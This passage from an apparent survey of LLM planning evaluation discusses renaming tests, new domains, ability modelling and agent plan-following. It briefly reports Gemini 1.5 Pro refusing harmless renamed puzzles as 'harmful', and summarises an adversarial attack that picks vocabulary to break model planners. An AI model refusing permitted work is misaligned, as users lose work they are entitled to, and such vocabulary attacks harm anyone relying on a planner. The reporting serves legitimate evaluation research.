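Neither gap is large enough to rank them. If the 245 and 234 are treated as two independent samples of 360 tasks, the success rates are 68.1% and 65.0%, and the 95% margin of error on the difference is

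$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.681\times 0.319+0.650\times 0.350}{360}}\approx 6.9\text{ percentage points},$$

more than twice the observed difference of 3.1 points. The two scores actually come from the same tasks, which could make the comparison more precise. But an 11-task lead would be statistically significant only if Gemini and the planner had different results on at most 31 tasks. That seems unlikely, because GPT-5 and LAMA had almost equal totals in the first version but different results on at least 105 tasks.

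Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 245 to 231 is within the same margin, so it could also be chance. GPT-5's drop of 53 tasks, about 15 percentage points, is too large to be chance.

These are still the most informative renaming results for strong models. No published test seems to cover models released after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the effect of renaming on the best current models is unknown.

### Recognizing a domain without its names

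Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized four of the eight domains even though every name was a random string. Renaming leaves the structure of a domain's rules unchanged, and that structure can be enough to identify the domain. Blocks World has four actions and five types of fact. Only one type of fact relates two objects (one block on another), only one involves no object (the hand is empty), and every action changes that last fact. A model that has seen many copies of the Blocks World file could identify it from this pattern and then use the clear-the-table recipe as usual.

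If recognition were the main reason that Gemini's score held up, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it didn't recognize. The per-domain results give these totals:

| Domains | Tasks | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that Gemini recognized | 180 | 104 | 97 | 7 (6.7%) |
| Four that it did not | 180 | 141 | 134 | 7 (5.0%) |

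The losses are almost the same, which suggests that Gemini didn't need to recognize a domain to plan in it. It also did worse in the recognized domains even with ordinary names, so they weren't simply the ones it was best at.

This evidence is modest because the numbers are small and combine gains with losses. In Transport, Gemini solved 30 tasks before renaming and 34 afterwards, so it must have solved 11 fewer tasks in the other three domains of whichever group contains Transport. A model may also recognize a domain without writing that down, so some of the "unrecognized" domains may have been familiar too.

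A more thorough disguise changes how the problem is represented. Bohnet and colleagues rewrote their large Blocks World problems as abstract operations on a graph, in which the table is a central node and each tower is a branch. This removes the vocabulary of blocks and makes the familiar set of actions harder to spot. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for many of these problems, but it began to fail earlier. In the set where the number of goal blocks increases, it failed occasionally from around 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150. Bohnet and colleagues see the successes as evidence of real reasoning about structure, but acknowledge that the earlier failures may reflect how rarely anyone presents a problem in this form. The graph version is still equivalent to Blocks World, so a model could in principle translate it back.

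### Renaming a few names at a time

Debnath and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only some of the names. They took 40 Blocks World instances that a simple search had solved and replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the names of actions and fact types with meaningless ones. They used Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model that is old by late-2026 standards.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans (of 40) | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
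|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% | 47–76% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% | 33–63% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% | 24–53% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% | 26–55% |

Because the instances and their shortest plans were the same at every level, Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how easily the model could interpret the vocabulary. The overall drop is probably real, but the results are too imprecise to show whether it is gradual. Blocks World has only nine names to replace, so the 25% level changes about two of them. Replacing "on" may well lower performance more than replacing "holding", so the result at each level could depend on which names were changed.

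Such effects can be unstable. In a separate comparison in the same study, which used newly generated sets of 40 instances each, the same Qwen model solved 30% with ordinary names and 35% with meaningless ones. The sets contained different problems, so this is weaker evidence than the gradual test. Debnath and colleagues say they can't explain the pattern. In the same comparison, the smaller Qwen2.5-14B fell from 40% to zero, and Google's Gemma2-9B from 40% to 27.5%.

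Qwen 2.5-72B never refused to answer, and its additional failures were actions that were malformed or not allowed in the current state. A malformed action, such as one with the wrong number of blocks, is a mistake in reading or copying the rules. An action that isn't allowed could be the same kind of mistake or a failure to keep track of the state. Neither type of error is specific evidence that the model had memorized plans.

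### What else can cause a drop

Ordinary names tell a reader things that may be useful but that a planner doesn't need. The word "holding" suggests that the hand is full and that the block is no longer on the table. If the predicate is renamed "p4", a model has to infer all of this from the effects of the actions and keep track of it for the whole plan. Names help in related tasks too. In one condition of *ALPSBench*, a benchmark discussed below, models write a domain's actions from little more than their names and parameters, and they often do as well as with a one-line description of each action. *GenePlan* (2026), which describes a way to have language models write planning programs, reports that removing the names from the PDDL severely impairs their ability to write working ones.

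Random strings also usually take several tokens each, which makes prompts longer and copying mistakes more likely. This probably matters less in Debnath and colleagues' test, because its names, such as "act1", are short.

Misleading words can cause failures unrelated to planning. Valmeekam and colleagues could not get any Mystery Blocksworld results for Gemini 1.5 Pro because it refused to answer on the grounds that its response would be harmful. Counting these refusals as wrong answers would have measured the model's caution rather than its planning ability.

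The choice of new names can greatly affect planning performance. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to choose names that make other models fail. They first trained it on random word substitutions that had worked well, then rewarded it for proposing sets of names that made the target model's plan fail, with a bonus for names far in meaning from the originals. The resulting names could cut planning performance by over 70%, including for strong reasoning models, and names chosen to defeat one model also worked against others.

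The results suggest that some replacement names themselves interfere with a model's reasoning. If a model failed only because it had memorized the original words, any replacement should do about the same damage. Obadinma and Zhu also found that the target models still showed some understanding of the renamed domain while their reasoning and self-correction got worse. But these names are deliberately chosen worst cases, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how a model would cope with an ordinary unfamiliar vocabulary.

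One result does favour the original interpretation, at least for GPT-4. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a list translating the Mystery Blocksworld names back into the ordinary ones. If the names' loss of meaning had been the only problem, its score should have recovered to about 35%, but it reached only 10%. GPT-4 could translate between descriptions and sometimes solve the ordinary problem, but it apparently couldn't combine the two. A reasoning model can write out the translation before planning, so this result may not apply to newer models.

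Testers could separate these explanations better by using several vocabularies. For example, they could rename the blocks as shipping containers and the hand as a crane, and give every action a new but sensible name. This would remove the standard words but keep most of the meaning. If a model did well with the containers but badly with random strings, its problem would be the lost meaning or the awkward strings. If it did badly with both, memorised wording would be a more plausible cause. Testers could also ask the model what is true after a single renamed action. If it can't answer, it has trouble reading the rules, and its failed plans are weak evidence of how well it can plan.

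### Is this still a test of planning?

A critic could object that renaming tests whether a model can manipulate meaningless symbols, which people rarely do when they plan. Someone who reorganizes a warehouse knows that boxes fall and that a full trolley can't take another crate. Using this knowledge is arguably part of being good at planning, and a test that removes it may underrate a useful model. People might also find Mystery Blocksworld very hard. Valmeekam and colleagues asked 50 people to each solve an ordinary Blocks World instance, and 39 succeeded, but they reported no human test of the renamed version, so there is no human score to compare with o1-preview's 53%.

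The objection is strong if the tester wants to know how well a model will plan in familiar settings, because the score with ordinary names is then the relevant one and a drop after renaming is mostly a warning about unusual vocabulary. It is weaker if the claim is that the model can plan from any set of stated rules. The renamed prompt contains everything needed to solve the problem, and real planning files can have abbreviations or product codes that mean nothing to an outsider. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of renaming more modestly than Valmeekam and colleagues did in 2023. It says renaming tests whether a model draws on common-sense knowledge and how much worse the model performs without it, and the test can support that claim.

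### New domains as a control

Writing a domain that no model has seen rules out familiarity better than renaming an old one. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 domains by hand for *ALPSBench*, on subjects from pizza-making to traffic jams. They required each domain to have its own planning dynamics and ruled out "costuming", their word for renaming an existing domain. They note that chatbots now often reproduce all of Blocks World or Gripper without being asked.

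In ALPSBench's main task, however, a model writes a domain's actions in PDDL from a description. Classical planners then produce the plans, so the benchmark does not test whether models can find them. Tantakoun and colleagues counted a model's version as equivalent to the original if the plans from each version also worked in the other. They tested nine models, mostly from 2025 or earlier. The strongest ones nearly always wrote valid PDDL for the 16 easier domains, but the best result, from GPT-5 mini, was only five equivalent domains. In the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was a missing condition, which allowed actions when they should not have been possible.

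These results show that valid code can still contain the wrong rules, as in the translation studies described earlier. Tantakoun and colleagues did not run the same test on well-known domains, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from novelty. Debnath and colleagues also wrote three new domains, but used them only to study plan-length prediction.

A better experiment would combine both methods and have models find plans under four conditions:

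| | Meaningful names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known domain | Familiar words and structure | Familiar structure only |
| New domain | Familiar meanings, new structure | Neither |

Suppose renaming the symbols in Blocks World lowers a model's score from 90% to 70%. If renaming also lowers its score in a new domain by 20 points, from 75% to 55%, memorized wording is an unlikely explanation for the loss in Blocks World, because the model can't have memorized the new domain's vocabulary. If renaming lowers the score in the new domain by only five points, about 15 of the 20 points lost in Blocks World were probably due to familiarity with its usual names.

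The gap between the two rows is harder to interpret. The model may do better in Blocks World because it recognizes the structure, or because the new domain is more difficult. Testers can match the problems by shortest plan length and by how many states a planner must search, but these measures only roughly predict difficulty for language models. Using several new domains would help, since they are unlikely to all be unusually hard.

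New domains also don't stay new. Tantakoun and colleagues plan to publish the descriptions, keep the correct PDDL private and score submissions on their own server. This works because the PDDL is the answer in their task. A test of planning has to include the PDDL in the question, so the tester must send it to every company whose model runs on that company's own servers. Testers would have to keep writing new domains or generate them with a program such as the one by Lacombe and colleagues.

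## Whether scores reflect one planning ability and carry over to other tasks

Planning may involve several abilities that a single percentage score combines. A model could be good at working out what an action does but poor at judging what is achievable, so two models with the same score could perform very differently on another task.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, uses a table of right and wrong answers to estimate both the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form, the chance that test taker $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

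$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the test taker's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

This formula assumes that if one model is more likely than another to answer one question correctly, it is more likely to answer every question correctly. If some models consistently do better on one type of question and others on another type, a single ability can't explain the results.

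In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a pattern in answers to questions from *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark's programs generate eight types of question about planning problems in 13 PDDL domains. One type asks for all the actions that are currently possible. In the three-block problem from the first section, these are unstacking C from A and picking up B. Another type asks for a fact that must become true in every plan, such as A being clear.

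Answers about what can never happen are the hardest to mark. If a model answers that a fact is unreachable, the marking program runs a planner with that fact as the goal and marks the answer wrong if the planner finds a plan. The question generator finds unreachable facts mainly by using the simplification that facts never become false, which can miss some of them. In the three-block problem, A would stay clear while the hand holds it, so putting A on itself would count as reachable. Kokel and colleagues leave out a question if they don't know of any unreachable fact and can't establish that every fact is reachable. This is sensible for accurate marking, but it also removes some of the harder cases.

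### One ability or two

Huang and colleagues used 130 questions of each type, 1,040 in total. They tested 11 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered directly, after written reasoning, or as agents that kept files of visited states and dead ends. Each combination of model and condition counted as a separate test taker.

They then compared statistical models with one to four abilities. Two abilities can combine by addition, so that strength in one makes up for weakness in the other, or by multiplication:

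$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_{i1}-b_{j1})\times\sigma(\theta_{i2}-b_{j2}).$$

Suppose both difficulties are zero and a model has abilities of 2 and −1. Its chance of success is $0.88\times0.27$, or about 24%. Raising the first ability to 4 increases this only to 26%, because the second factor is still 0.27. Raising the second ability to 1 instead gives $0.88\times0.73$, or 64%. A developer who improves only the first ability will see little progress on questions that need both.

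The product form with two abilities fitted best overall. The table shows how hard each question type was on the second ability, where zero is average.

| What the model has to find | Difficulty on the second ability |
|---|---|
| An action that can never become possible | +3.63 |
| All actions that are possible now | +1.06 |
| A fact that must become true in every plan | +0.64 |
| A fact that can never become true | +0.50 |
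| An action that brings the goal closer | −0.18 |
| The facts that an action changes | −0.85 |
| The first illegal step in a plan | −1.64 |
| One or two unnecessary steps in a plan | −3.17 |

Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning, judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. They call the second structural enumeration, working out what is reachable across the whole set of states. Operational reasoning improved strongly with model size, while structural enumeration hardly improved. Written reasoning raised the first ability by 1.81 units, enough to raise a 50% chance of success on that factor to 86%. It lowered the second by 0.39 units, which would reduce a 50% chance to 40%.

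The evidence for two abilities is weaker than the paper suggests. On answers held out from the fitting, a model with one ability predicted 84.7% correctly and a model with two predicted 86.1%, so the second ability improves prediction only slightly. Huang and colleagues also cite the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters. Their published values imply a sample size of nine, but the data had about 30 test takers and 31,000 answers. With either of those as the sample size, the criterion would favour a single ability.

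The comparison between adding and multiplying is also uninformative, because every question in the additive formula depends on a single number, $\theta_{i1}+\theta_{i2}$, so the formula can't represent two separate abilities. A better alternative would let some questions depend more on the first ability and others more on the second.

The nature of the second ability is also uncertain. The task of listing all currently possible actions scores above average on it, although this task requires no knowledge of distant states. Both this task and the reachability questions require a model to find answers without options to choose from. When the models could choose from four options, accuracy rose by 63 percentage points each on possible actions and unreachable actions. Guessing explains part of this rise, but the second ability may partly be the ability to search thoroughly for an answer.

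An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B partly supports the original interpretation. When Huang and colleagues added a complete list of reachable states to the prompt, the model's accuracy on unreachable facts rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%. But the supplied list raised accuracy on unreachable actions only from 7% to 10%, and it did not help with facts that every plan needs.

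Huang and colleagues did not test large proprietary models, and they acknowledge that different abilities may emerge at larger scales. Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models can already rival classical planners at producing plans, but this doesn't show that the models can judge whether a goal is unreachable. A solver can prove that a goal is reachable by finding one valid plan, but to prove that it is unreachable, the solver has to rule out every possible plan. Benchmarks that contain only solvable problems never require this.

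### Three meanings of planning

People who disagree about whether language models can plan often mean different things by the word.

- **Producing a valid plan.** Only the output matters. A model that uses the clear-the-table recipe in Blocks World can plan in this sense.
- **Searching over an internal model of the world.** The solver predicts what each of several actions would lead to, compares the results and then chooses. This describes how the solver reaches a plan, and a plan found this way may still be invalid if the predictions are wrong.
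- **Acting well over a long task.** The agent carries out its plan, notices when something unexpected happens, and revises the plan or gives up when it should.

Generated puzzles with a validator directly test whether a model can produce a valid plan. They provide only indirect evidence that the model found the plan by searching, because a validator also accepts plans produced from a memorized recipe. Problems on which known recipes fail give better evidence of search, as do questions about the effects of actions, since a solver must be able to predict the next state to search reliably. A written chain of reasoning may include such predictions, but only if the model can describe each state compactly enough to keep track of it, which is easy for five blocks but much harder for a busy warehouse.

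Most puzzles barely test planning in the third sense, because the model submits a complete plan and never sees the result of carrying it out.

An agent can write a plan and then fail to follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan and then act step by step with the plan in view. They checked whether the agent carried out all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Agents did this in 12% to 25% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified, where they fix faults in software, and in 42% to 68% on WebArena, a set of website tasks.

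Longer plans were much less likely to be followed in full, which is partly unavoidable because they contain more steps to miss. Departing from a plan can be the right response to new information, but these departures seemed to do some harm. When Oota and colleagues used software that enforced the chosen type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the ALFWorld gain may have come from trying several plans and keeping the best attempt, which was the most successful method there.

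### A richer generated world

Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *HeroBench* that Blocks World and similar puzzles are poor proxies for real planning because they lack its complexity and variety. Their alternative is a role-playing game with 70 locations, 25 types of monster and 208 items. In a typical task, a model has to work out what equipment would defeat a particular monster, gather the materials, make the equipment and win the fight. It submits the whole sequence as a short program.

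A generator creates these tasks too. It picks a monster and simulates fights to find a winning set of equipment in which every item is necessary. It then removes some of the items, which the player has to make again. The difficulty depends on how many items are missing and how much work each one takes to make.

Grok 4 solved 92% of the 180 game tasks that Anokhin and colleagues used, GPT-5 84%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63% and DeepSeek R1 22%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 solved almost the same number of tasks in the broad PDDL test by Corrêa and colleagues, so their PDDL totals did not predict the gap between them in the game. However, two models are too few for a general conclusion, and the two studies may have used different versions of R1.

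The gap may not be entirely due to differences in planning ability. Choosing equipment involves calculating damage from four elements, each with its own resistances, and the stronger models failed mostly at this step. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 38% of the tasks, and in more than half of those failures its only mistake was the choice of equipment. A richer task can therefore be closer to real work but make it harder to tell why a model fails.

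Small additions to the rules also had large effects, as CoPE's added constraints did in Blocks World. In the hardest group of 20 tasks, GPT-5 solved 11 in the basic version but only three when the character first had to practise mining and other skills to make the equipment. Grok 4 fell from 16 to 13. All these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

HeroBench tasks are still very unlike ordinary work, because the prompt contains the relevant rules, the goal never changes, and every action in the published experiments had a predictable result.

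### The same problems with real actions

A score may not carry over even when the underlying problem stays the same. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) described 50 PDDL tasks in ordinary prose and posed each one in two ways. In the offline version, an LLM had to write a complete plan. In the online version, it used tools to inspect the situation and take actions one at a time, and a single illegal action ended the attempt. A hidden PDDL model checked every action in both versions.

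All four models did worse online than offline, although the online version should be no harder. An agent can look up the full description, write a complete plan as it would offline, and then carry it out within the limit on tool calls. With the simplest method in each version, GPT-4o fell from 57.5% of the 40 solvable tasks offline to 40% online, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 45% to 32.5%. More elaborate prompting raised the best offline result to 77.5%, but no agent design raised the best online result above 40%.

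The agents inspected the current state before only 7% of their actions, and about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an illegal action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suspect that the agents committed to actions before they had a full plan. They chose older models without extended reasoning, so these percentages don't describe the systems of late 2026. The comparison still shows that changing only how a model works on a problem can lower its score.

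### Recognizing impossible tasks

Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. The models recognized that a task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. Of the 22 offline successes, 13 came from a single task in which a robot could never pick up a ball. The models wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts, but this was because they rarely considered impossibility, not because they were careful about claiming it.

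A model that plans better on solvable tasks isn't necessarily better at refusing impossible ones. *Agent Planning Benchmark* reports results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on tasks that involve software tools. GPT-5 wrote a correct complete plan for 74.5% of the solvable tasks, compared with 19.5% for GPT-4o. But the two models refused impossible tasks at similar rates when the requirements were contradictory (80% for GPT-5 and 78% for GPT-4o) or information was missing (40% and 39%). GPT-5 did better when a necessary tool was missing, refusing 75% of those tasks compared with 30% for GPT-4o.

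A benchmark with only solvable problems would show the large gain in planning but not the lack of progress on contradictions and missing information. An agent that can't recognize an impossible request may waste hours on it or take harmful actions trying to fulfill it.

### Correlation with agent tasks

The most direct evidence would come from testing the same models on generated planning problems and real agent tasks, then comparing the scores. No published study seems to report this comparison for generated planning problems on their own, and the closest studies each lack something important.

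*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts scores on four expensive agent benchmarks from a small selection of questions drawn from 19 cheap benchmarks, including PlanBench and the original ACPBench. The method predicted the scores of each of 14 models after being fitted to the other 13, with an average error of less than four percentage points. This is useful for saving money on testing, but the 19 benchmarks also include questions on code, mathematics and following instructions, so the result doesn't show how well planning problems alone would predict the scores.

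Whole benchmarks can be much worse than selected questions at predicting performance on agent tasks. *APTBench* (2025) reports that scores on general tests of knowledge, code and mathematics mostly correlate negatively with scores on agent tests. That comparison did not include generated planning problems. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) included Sokoban and found that scores on it correlated strongly with mathematics and coding scores across eight models. This suggests that Sokoban reflects some broader strength, but it does not show whether Sokoban scores predict performance on agent tasks, because mathematics and coding tests are not among them.

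The highest correlation comes from *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models that can process images on 1,000 questions about generated games and 400 about real photographs and videos. The correlation between overall scores on games and on real scenes was 0.935. For the sequential planning questions, it was about 0.91, calculated from the published scores.

Much of the correlation between the planning games and real-world planning probably arises because some models are better at everything, not because planning ability carries over. In the same table, scores on the planning games correlate almost as well with real-world spatial reasoning (0.90) and with spotting fine visual details (0.85). The correlation also depends on the wide range of models tested, from tiny open ones to leading proprietary ones. Among the six models that scored above 50% on the planning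 games, the correlation with real-world planning is only about 0.2, although six models are too few to measure it well. All the tasks are also questions with a single answer, so they don't test whether a model can act.

A more informative study would compare models of similar general strength and include a control, such as mathematics scores. If planning scores still predicted success on agent tasks after accounting for mathematics scores, they would be measuring something specific and useful. Zhao and colleagues found training gains on travel benchmarks, but these can't answer the question because they show what a model learns from problems rather than what its score predicts.

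*Agent Planning Benchmark* describes an experiment on the related question of whether better plans lead to better results. Three models wrote plans for 200 tasks in each of two simulated tool-using environments, then revised them after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The same software carried out both versions. In $\tau^2$-bench, which simulates customer service, the share of correct plans rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, but the average reward, initially 0.56 to 0.62, rose by only 0.03 to 0.07. Better plans seem to help, but much of an agent's success evidently depends on other things.

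### Isolating planning or leaving out its difficulties

The case for generated problems is that they isolate a skill agents need. When an agent fails to book a flight on a website, it may have planned badly, misread the page, clicked the wrong button or not known how the site works. In Blocks World, the tester can give the model every relevant fact and check every step. A model that can't order six actions correctly under these conditions is unlikely to do better when it also has to discover the rules.

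The argument against isolating planning from everything else is that this also removes much of what makes planning hard, such as incomplete information and changing conditions. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) makes a similar criticism of PlanBench, which uses fixed problems and gives agents no tools for carrying out a plan and adapting it. Someone organizing a conference, for example, rarely has all the facts at the start. Much of the skill is in deciding what to find out, what to book early and what to leave open in case the speaker cancels.

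Both arguments can be right if success on a real task follows the product formula above. Suppose an agent must plan well, read its surroundings correctly and recover from surprises, and its chances of doing these are 95%, 60% and 50% respectively. It succeeds about 29% of the time, and perfect planning would raise this only to 30%. A high score on generated problems is then a poor guide to the agent's overall success, although a very low score would be a serious warning.

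Even that warning has exceptions, because an agent can sometimes compensate for poor planning by passing the problem to a classical planner, or by taking one sensible step at a time where mistakes are easy to undo. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark* experiment, writing a plan before acting made little difference on ToolSandbox, the other environment, and one model did slightly worse with a plan.

Generators can also include some of the missing difficulties. The Blocks World environment in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* lets agents execute actions through tools, replan after a failure and work with incomplete information. A tester could hide which block is at the bottom of a tower until the agent has removed the others, or change the goal halfway through. A program could still check every action against the rules, but the tester would have to decide what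 counts as good planning when the best choice depends on something the agent doesn't yet know. An agent that guesses correctly may finish sooner than one that sensibly checks first, so scoring only the final result could reward the worse decision.
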